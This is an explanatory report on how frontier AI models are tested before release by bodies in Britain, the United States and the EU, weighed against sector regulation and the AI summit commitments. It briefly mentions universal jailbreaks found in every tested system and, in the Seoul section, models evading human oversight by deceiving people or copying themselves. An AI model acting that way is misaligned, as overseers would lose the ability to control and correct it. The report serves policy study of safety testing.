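# Testing frontier AI models before release: a regulatory track separate from sector regulation

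## What does it mean to assess a frontier model before deployment?

Pre-deployment assessment means examining an AI model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before its developer releases it outside the company. It applies mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each have a specialist public body for these models that works separately from the regulators overseeing AI in fields such as finance, medicine or broadcasting.

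Assessment of a frontier model before deployment can be voluntary or required by law. British and American testers receive models because developers have agreed to supply them. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and the European Commission can fine those that do not comply. Britain's AI Security Institute neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye explained in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*; it passes its findings to the developer, who can then strengthen the model's safeguards. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute judged the science too young for outside testers to certify a model as safe.

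Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name on 14 February 2025. In October 2026 its scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a note to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards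 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). This report calls it CAISI throughout, as most of the relevant documents do.

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

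### Model, system and use

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It turns an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output. A system combines one or more models with other software so that people can use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components. A use is what somebody does with a system. A student may use a chatbot to revise for an exam, and a bank may use software built on the same model to sort loan applications.

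The distinction matters for testing because the added components change what a model can do. Filters can block dangerous requests, while scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer, can make the same model considerably more capable. A test result therefore applies to the model in the set-up the testers used. In June 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, acknowledged this limit in its own testing: "No evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack, or real-world workflow" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*). Testing again is a partial remedy, and the AI Security Institute suggests doing so after release when a developer links a model to new tools such as web search, trains it further for a particular field, or lets it take in longer documents.

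### From training to a product on sale

Development starts with pre-training, in which a model learns patterns from a very large collection of text, images and other data. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the resulting base model in post-training, by showing it good answers, rewarding the outputs it should produce and penalising others. Staff usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

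At this point the company can start using the model internally, for example to write code or assist researchers, without releasing it. Outsiders know little about this internal deployment, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. A test before public release may come well after the developer's staff have begun to rely on the model. Some models are released only after a long wait, or never. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

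GPT-5.6, a series of three OpenAI models, illustrates the stages that follow. OpenAI showed the series to the US government and then, in June 2026, opened it to a small group of partners at the administration's request, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. The government had approved all 20 partners in this limited release, and one way to access the models was through Bedrock, an Amazon software platform. OpenAI accepted the procedure as a short-term step but objected to making it the default. Developers also limit releases on their own initiative. Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, restricted its model Claude Mythos to vetted partners to reduce the risk that criminals would exploit its ability to find software flaws.

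On 8 July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the Commerce Department had cleared the model for wide public release. The executive order that President Trump had signed in June called only for a voluntary framework rather than licensing, with government access for up to 30 days before a planned release. OpenAI still had reason to wait, because two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, Anthropic had suspended its most capable models after the government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. A voluntary test can come to look much like an approval when the government has other powers it could use.

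At the end of the chain, another firm, called a downstream developer, sells a product built on the model. It can connect its own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. It might build a customer-service chatbot with its own instructions, data and branding, and customers may not know whose model they are using. When access is through an API, the original developer still controls the model, so it can correct a fault for everyone at once or cut off access, as Anthropic did.

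Real development is less orderly than this sequence. Developers update models after release and increasingly sell agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that agents blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment, and that pre-release tests alone are a poor guide to how an agent will behave in operation.

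### Open-weight release

A developer may instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download the model and run or alter it without the developer's involvement. The benefits are substantial. Researchers can study the model closely, small organisations can adapt it to a minority language or a specialised job, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

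The developer of an open-weight model cannot take it back after release. Websites that host the files can delete them, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and share it. The developer also cannot make people install a correction. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove the model's safeguards fairly easily, for instance by retraining it on harmful examples, and can then run it where nobody monitors them.

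If testers find a serious fault in a closed model after release, the developer can still repair or withdraw it. Copies of an open-weight model can't be recalled, so testers' findings can change what the public receives only if they come before publication. Testers also have to consider what the model could do after someone modifies it maliciously, as well as what it does when tested. A developer can reduce the danger somewhat with a staged release, widening access group by group before the weights become public. CAISI's remit also includes foreign models, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published with open weights on 16 June 2026.

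### Capability evaluations, safeguards and red teaming

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Some evaluations consist of questions, while others set a practical task such as a cyberattack in a simulated network. DualChem, which Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. The aim is to learn about uplift, the help that a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such a score does not establish that a novice could make a weapon. Testers can get better evidence by comparing how people perform a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search,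 but these studies are slow and hard to design.

Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking account holders. Recognising a risky request and declining it are separate abilities. In the DualChem tests, models mostly answered even the questions they had identified as open to misuse.

A jailbreak is a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across the model's safety rules. AISI's specialists needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described as a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still found a way past the protections of every system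 they tested.

Red teaming is the deliberate search for failures of this kind. Red teamers may work through the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime, or start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model will go along. Software can also do much of the search. Engadget reported that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of chip time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

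Because a model's refusal can hide what it is able to do, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows roughly what an attacker could obtain if the safeguards failed. Measuring how hard it is to make the safeguards fail requires a separate test on the model with them in place.

### The two tracks

A sector regulator is a public body that oversees one field, including the use of AI in it. Depending on the field, it may license firms, set product standards, investigate complaints or impose penalties. It normally acts after somebody has built a system for a purpose within its field. For example, a financial regulator would look at a bank that uses AI to sort loan applications, but would not ordinarily examine the underlying model before OpenAI or Google released it.

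The US road-safety regulator runs vehicles with crash-test dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, as the Associated Press described in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has a finished product to test and a fairly clear idea of its purpose. Medicines regulators go further and decide whether a drug may be sold, so examination before release is not unique to AI. The frontier track differs in what it examines. The commentary on Mondaq compares an AI system in a high-risk use, such as credit scoring, to a supersonic aircraft, and a general-purpose model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could go into many machines, civilian or military. The core of the case for a separate track is that such a model may be dangerous before anyone knows where it will be used.

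| | Frontier-model track | Sector track |
|---|---|---|
| Object of examination | The model and its safeguards, whatever its later use | A product, service or firm in one field |
| Timing | Before release where testers have access, and again afterwards | Usually when a product reaches the market or a firm puts it to use; before sale in some fields, such as medicines |
| Examiner | AISI in the UK, CAISI in the US; in the EU the developer, under the AI Office's supervision | The regulator for finance, medicines, road safety and so on |
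| Harms in view | Large-scale harms, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human oversight | Harms to customers, patients or road users, such as unfair lending or unsafe devices |
| Power | AISI and CAISI: access by agreement, no power to approve or ban; European Commission: legal enforcement, including fines | Varies by field: standards, licences, penalties, withdrawal from sale |

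The separation is less strict than the table makes it look. Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, US regulators are to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. AISI has no regulatory powers, but its work informs how other British agencies use theirs. CAISI appears to have less influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, no law obliges federal officials or AI companies to act on CAISI's findings, and the agency played only a minor part when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

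## Why not leave frontier models to sector regulators?

The simplest way to regulate a new technology is to give the job to existing regulators, and the United Kingdom at first chose to do this with AI. The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) proposed to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers reasoned that a chatbot summarising a long article carries very different risks from the same technology giving medical advice. Existing regulators understood the risks in their own fields, so ministers gave them five principles to apply there: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force at first, and ministers ruled out a new AI regulator.

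The government could already see where leaving AI to sector regulators might fail. Its white paper has a section on foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable of these. The government thought that large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. It also warned that a defect in one could quickly affect every product adapted from it. Even so, it judged specific rules premature because they might stifle innovation and slow adoption, and it did not want to hold developers responsible for too much of what other companies did with their models. It would monitor the field instead, and one idea was to make developers report models over a certain size. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a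 British think tank, welcomed the recognition that foundation models may need different regulation from applications in a particular sector.

Four months after the white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued at length for separate rules for frontier models. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They accepted that sector rules are valuable, but expected them to leave some of the largest risks uncovered.

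The British government moved in the same direction in February 2024 with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the white paper consultation. It kept the use-based approach for the large majority of AI systems but treated "highly capable general-purpose AI" separately. These systems presented some of the greatest potential risk, yet existing regulation covered them least and their developers had the least clear legal duties. The white paper had already made the points about remits and shared defects, so ministers seem mainly to have given them more weight. They expected every country to want binding rules for such developers eventually. But they would not legislate until they had concluded that voluntary measures and existing powers were inadequate, and that new rules would reduce the risk substantially without unduly dampening innovation and competition. In the meantime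 they relied on companies' voluntary commitments and on AISI's specialist testers.

### The case for a separate track

The case for a separate track rests partly on plain facts about the industry and partly on empirical claims that could turn out false or stop being true.

The same frontier model can be used in every sector. Its developer may offer it directly as a chatbot while other companies build it into recruitment software, legal tools and medical products, each under a different regulator. By itself, this is not much of an argument for a separate track, since spreadsheets are also used in every sector and no government tests them before release. The argument also depends on the claim that something about the model causes harm that sector regulators cannot address.

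Severe harm can come from people whom no sector regulator licenses, such as someone who breaks into a company's network or tries to make a nerve agent. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues therefore doubted that governments could prevent such harm by regulating easily identified users in a few safety-critical sectors, though they wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this dangerous. Their reasoning is sound, but how much it matters depends on how much a model adds to what a criminal could already do, which has to be measured and changes over time. For cyberattacks, the argument no longer relies on forecasts, because Claude Mythos is already skilled at finding software flaws. Evidence on biological weapons is harder to obtain, because nobody can ethically run a full test of whether a model helps someone make one.

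A fault in a frontier model can reach every product built on it. The UK government illustrated part of the problem with a fictional job applicant, Ms Smith. An accountancy firm rejects her application using a recruitment tool bought from a software company. The software company built the tool on a foreign developer's model, which was trained on biased employment records. It would be difficult to hold anyone but the accountancy firm liable under equality law. Yet the firm cannot retrain the model, and the developer has little legal reason to do so. If a hospital uses the same model, the same bias may affect its patients. A downstream company's own instructions, data and filters can suppress a fault or make it worse, so how often faults spread this way has to be measured.

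Developers know more about their models than the state does. When the British government described AISI's purpose in 2024, it admitted that it did not fully understand what the most powerful systems could do. Sector regulators are poorly placed to find out. A financial regulator can demand documents from a bank, but the bank may know little about a model it rents from another company. A disclosure law could give the state some of this information without government testing, although the government also noted that competition may give developers commercial incentives that conflict with the public good.

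Developers cannot disclose what they have missed. Anderljung and colleagues explain that a model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power. But particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly, though researchers dispute how to interpret these jumps. It is less disputed that users find abilities developers overlooked. For example, people discovered that a language model gave markedly better answers when simply asked to reason step by step. Such discoveries are a good reason to examine models, but they also limit what any examination before release can establish.

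Release may be irreversible for open-weight models and partly so for closed ones. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. Even when developers kept their weights private, rivals commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one or two years. Running a model costs far less than creating it, so many more people can misuse a dangerous model than could have built one. But these facts also weaken the case for testing before release. If a rival will soon reproduce a dangerous capability, holding back one model only delays the danger, and a thief may steal a model before anybody has tested it.

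Expertise in testing AI models is scarce. A 2023 UK government white paper found possible gaps in expertise at many regulators, though not all. Some lacked technical knowledge of AI, and some lacked staff who understood how several sets of rules could apply to one use of AI. The following year the government announced £10 million to build up regulators' skills. A regulator without its own experts has to rely on those of the industry it oversees, which makes it easier for the industry to steer the rules (regulatory capture). The shortage could ease as more people learn to test models. It is also a reason to put testers in one place rather than to write separate rules. A central team could advise the existing regulators, an option the white paper raised.

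Separate legal duties need stronger support, and they get it mainly from two of the premises: some severe harms involve no regulated firm, and some faults can be repaired only at the source. Anderljung and colleagues thought both reasons sufficient for government to set safety standards for developers, demand information from them and enforce compliance. They also proposed that the result of a risk assessment should decide how a developer may release a model:

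- If the assessment finds no severe risk, even allowing for later improvements, the developer needs no extra restrictions.
- If it is inconclusive, the developer should monitor the model closely for a period, such as 12 months, and keep its weights from high-risk parties.
- If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, the developer should add protections, such as checking customers' identities and prohibiting certain applications.
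- If the developer cannot reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not release the model.

They also considered requiring licences to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop one, but only for the highest-risk activities. They thought licences could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023.

### One model, three users

Suppose a developer offers a general-purpose model in Britain through an API. A bank uses it in a customer chatbot, a medical software company builds it into a hospital tool that suggests diagnoses, and a criminal uses it under a false name to look for weaknesses in a company's network.

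If a bank's chatbot misstates the charges on loans, the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how banks treat their customers, can require the bank to put this right. If the chatbot mishandles personal data, the Information Commissioner's Office can also act; the UK government noted in 2024 that the office had already used data protection law against organisations using AI. The bank itself can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, change supplier or switch the chatbot off. All of these measures can work even if nobody tested the model before release.

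Next, the hospital tool misses serious illness. If it counts as a medical device, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can hold its manufacturer to account, have an unsafe device removed from the market and, in serious cases, seek a prosecution. The agency is also much better placed than AISI to judge the tool. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a real case that shows why, although it did not involve a general-purpose model. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that seemed highly accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Testing a frontier model in AISI's offices would be even further removed from hospital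 use than Epic's own checks were.

Suppose both failures began when the developer updated the model and made it worse at admitting uncertainty. The financial regulator sees misleading chatbots and the medicines regulator sees missed diagnoses. Each can deal with the product it regulates, but neither ordinarily examines the model, so they may not realise that the failures share a cause. The developer can correct the fault for both customers at once. A specialist tester that compared the old and new versions would have a reasonable chance of finding the fault, but only if the tester knew what to look for.

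No sector regulator supervises criminals who use a model to break into networks. The police can investigate, usually after the attack and only if they can identify the attacker. In 2024 the UK government was still reviewing how well existing criminal law covered offences committed with AI. If the victim has a regulator, that regulator can demand stronger network security beforehand. The developer can look for suspicious requests and close the criminal's account, but not if the criminal has downloaded an open-weight model. Before release, the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the model. AISI can warn the developer at that stage that the model is unusually good at breaking into networks, but cannot order it to do anything.

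The example supports a separate track for only one of the three users, and partly supports using it for a fault that the other two share. It also shows that sector regulators still have a lot of work to do, however well AISI does its job.

### Does the danger lie in the model or in its use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against model testing as a route to safety in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil. They contend that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. For example, a phishing email, sent to trick somebody into opening a harmful link, may look like any other email about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email never receives, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from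 writing emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Much of the information is already online, and the hard part is obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions a terrorist would ask concern ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to legitimate scientists. Propagandists can get around a truthful model even more easily, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of harmful websites, for instance, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

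McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, such as the road layout, speed limits and weather for a self-driving car. They call this "downstream" safety. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", meaning that it concerns properties that do not depend on one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

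The phishing argument shows that a government cannot test a model once and declare it safe, which AISI does not attempt to do. The argument is weaker against tests of what a model can do. Testers do not need to know who the victim will be to learn whether a model can scan a network, find a weakness, break in and hide its tracks.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this second kind of testing. They want red teaming to give early warning of what the newest models let attackers do, such as carry out an automated cyberattack, and they want third parties to lead it. A developer that builds the best possible attack tool may discover a danger it cannot remove, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway, so it has an incentive not to look. This is a strong argument for an independent testing body, and it comes from two people who criticize the assumption many others would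 use to defend one.

A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, adds that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its setting. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how many of the serious dangers fall into each group. If most of them resemble phishing, where each request looks innocent, safeguards in the model will do little and sector defences will have to prevent most of the harm. Changes to the model will matter more if more of the dangers require help that testers can recognise as dangerous. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between cyberattacks and weapons.

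Narayanan and Kapoor propose measuring a model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing models and ordinary tools. They and their colleagues had earlier judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated detection of software flaws and substantial for sexual images of people made without their consent. The judgement about software flaws now looks dated, given Claude Mythos. The method is still useful, and it makes the same comparison as a good uplift study.

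### Governor Newsom's veto

California nearly gave frontier models their own law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

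Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message gave two reasons that are relevant to any separate track (Newsom, 2024). He objected that selecting models by cost and size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

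The worry about specialised models is well founded. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked a narrow drug-discovery system for highly toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues still left narrow models out of their proposal, because somebody who builds a model to find toxins usually knows what it is for, and existing laws can target that purpose directly. The UK government also thought existing regulators were more likely to cover narrow systems. A small general-purpose model with dangerous abilities would be a harder case, because it could fall outside both the size test and the sector rules. How soon such models appear is an empirical question, and the answer matters more for deciding which models a separate regulatory track should cover than for deciding whether to create one.

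Newsom's complaint about basic functions is less convincing. The same model that writes a birthday poem may also be able to find a flaw in a power company's software, and its developer cannot separate the two uses before release. Exempting the model because most people will use it for poems makes little sense. His complaint would be stronger against a law that imposed duties on everyone who built a poem-writing app with the model.

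He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. He also cited the national security guidance that CAISI was preparing. He did not argue for leaving everything to sector regulators, so his veto is better evidence against choosing models by size than against having special rules for some models.

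### Would separate rules entrench large companies?

Developers have to pay for safety plans, secure facilities and outside tests however few customers they have. Large companies can spread that cost, while a small competitor may give up. Officials who come to depend on large companies for expertise may also write rules that suit those companies. Critics have some reason to be suspicious of *Frontier AI Regulation*, since several of its authors worked for companies that would have been among the first to qualify for a licence.

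Anderljung and colleagues accept that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, that industry could capture the regulator, and that governments could abuse their control over AI. To reduce these risks, they suggest subsidies for smaller organisations, powers to act against abuses of market dominance, and advice from academics and civil society. None of these is certain to work. Much of their case also depends on the assumption that building a highly capable model will continue to require large resources. If millions of people could afford to build one, they say, it might be better to regulate uses and protect likely targets.

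Voluntary tests for a handful of wealthy developers probably create only a small barrier to entry, and a licence would create a much larger one. Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose, because they cannot satisfy a regulator by promising to withdraw a model later. Holding them back would do real harm, since the UK government found that open release had on the whole been good for innovation, transparency and accountability. But it also saw a growing consensus for exploring pre-release tests of the most powerful models, including open ones.

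Critics of model rules tend to overlook that sector regulation also favours large companies. When the law holds only the last firm in the chain responsible, a small accountancy firm pays for the faults of a model made by one of the richest companies in the world. The UK government warned in 2023 that misplaced liability of this kind could discourage businesses from adopting AI. Duties on the developer would move some of the burden to the company best able to carry it. The net effect on competition would depend on how much the rules cost and whom they cover, and only experience can show whether it would be good or bad.

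### Do future dangers crowd out present ones?

Some critics think the whole subject distracts governments from harm that AI is already doing. The AI Now Institute's chapter *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that companies constantly promise artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people at most kinds of mental work) within months or weeks because this helps them attract investment. It says such talk skews debates about how AI affects society. An opinion piece by AlgoSoc (2023) said that the summit that launched Britain's frontier agenda looked increasingly like "safety washing" and had turned AI policy in the wrong direction.

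The companies' own priorities may make this worse. In the July 2026 article *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human), Andrew Maynard credits leading developers with mapping their models' risks diligently, but focuses on the "orphan" risks that their priorities leave out. A government that tests mainly for the dangers on the developers' lists could miss these orphan risks too.

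A separate track for frontier models does not require governments to neglect present harms. Anderljung and colleagues wanted it to be one part of a wider policy and called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems. The British government said in 2024 that it would keep working on discrimination, electoral interference and intellectual property while AISI examined new models. But ministers' time and public money are limited, so a frontier track could still draw both away from present harms, whatever its supporters intend. Finding out whether it does would require comparing what governments spend and enforce on each track. In California, at least, frontier rules did not displace work on present harms in 2024. Newsom rejected the frontier bill in the same month that he signed more than a dozen others on specific, known risks from AI.

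The dangers called "speculative" also vary widely in how much evidence supports them. Cyberattacks are an existing crime, and models are getting better at carrying them out. In 2024 the UK government still described the likelihood of losing control over highly autonomous systems as a matter of debate. Someone who thinks loss of control is a remote danger can still support testing models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

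### Resilience as the alternative

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the newest version of the opposing case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast the technology improves. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right about that, keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands cannot be society's main protection. They want many kinds of defence against the risks, with making models behave well as only one part, and think that resilience, which they call the most neglected part, must become central.

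Resilience is the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and RAND (2026) also recommended it as the central goal of AI policy. Much of the work falls within particular sectors. Banks need ways to contain a break-in, and hospitals need to keep treating patients when their software fails. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. Some defences would work whichever model a criminal used. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether the customer got the design from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

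This position would give sector regulators a larger share of the money and attention, and it is persuasive for widely available capabilities. It is weaker as an argument against testing before release, because defenders need to know what attackers will soon be able to do and need time to prepare. Anderljung and colleagues compare delaying the release of model weights to the way security researchers keep a newly found software flaw secret until the affected companies have had time to repair it. A delay of a few weeks or months will not replace the years of work needed to build resilience. A delay can help a bank or hospital only if the warning reaches it, and AISI gives its findings first to the developer.

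## What did the AI summits contribute?

The AI summits helped turn frontier model testing from a British project into one that nine countries and the European Union now share, at least on questions of method. The summits relied entirely on voluntary promises. Governments kept several of theirs, while companies have kept some of theirs late or only in part, and have not kept others.

### From taskforce to institute

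The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, according to Computer Weekly. Ministers modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce and chose a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, to lead it, according to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The taskforce's original job included researching AI safety and helping Britain adopt AI. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating the risks of the most capable systems.

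Outsiders were testing frontier models, and companies had agreed to it, before any summit took place. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), Hogarth argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests because AI companies otherwise risked "marking their own homework". When he arrived in June, the taskforce's department employed only one researcher with frontier AI experience. He hired quickly and brought in outside specialists such as ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also promised the taskforce deep access to their models.

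But the taskforce was temporary, and most of the companies whose models it wanted to test were American. The government addressed both problems at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It turned the taskforce into AISI, with a larger mission and a longer-term footing (Hogarth, *third progress report*, 2024). It also asked other governments and the companies to endorse state testing.

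### The two Bletchley texts

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. Each country would write its own policies, which might include tools for safety testing and public bodies able to use them, but none promised to test a model. The signatories said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

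A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China is not on the list. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after deployment. They planned to invest in public-sector testing, work towards shared standards, and share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, when it was safe to do so. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies.

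The companies agreed to much less. They recognised the importance of working with governments on testing and accepted a responsibility to test their own models. The text does not commit them to hand over each new model, give testers a minimum amount of time with it, or delay a release if the results are bad. It is a chair's summary of a meeting, which is weaker than a signed agreement. Three months later Hogarth wrote that companies had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". Executives may well have said so at the meeting, but a company that withheld a model would not clearly violate the published text.

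The statement also left Britain in an awkward position. It gave the main responsibility for outside evaluation to the country where a model is developed, and Britain was building a testing body but had few frontier developers of its own. Governments reserved the right to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, wherever the models came from, but in practice AISI's access would depend on the goodwill of American companies and the tolerance of the US government.

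### Seoul: thresholds and a network

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. By then AISI had tested a frontier model before its release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Britain had also signed a memorandum with the United States for their institutes to work together on tests, and announced a partnership with Canada.

The ten countries and the EU that had taken part in the Bletchley testing session signed the Seoul Declaration. In an annex, they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" to advance the science of AI safety. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the annex, in which leaders wrote that members "may" share information about models, monitor safety incidents and create evaluations together.

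Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a broader statement the next day. They said a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the following summit in France. China signed neither this statement nor the Seoul Declaration. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, it declined to sign the Declaration but did not rule out taking part in future.

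Companies made the most specific promises of any summit. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. The text, as copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to:

- assess a frontier model's risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
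- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it was adequately reduced;
- explain what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
- publish a safety framework covering these points before the summit in France;
- report publicly on how it was carrying all this out, except where this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

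The commitments are looser on outside testing. Companies should consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by independent experts and by the government of the country where they have their headquarters. They should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are American, the commitments gave AISI no particular claim to test their models.

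### Paris and New Delhi: investment and access

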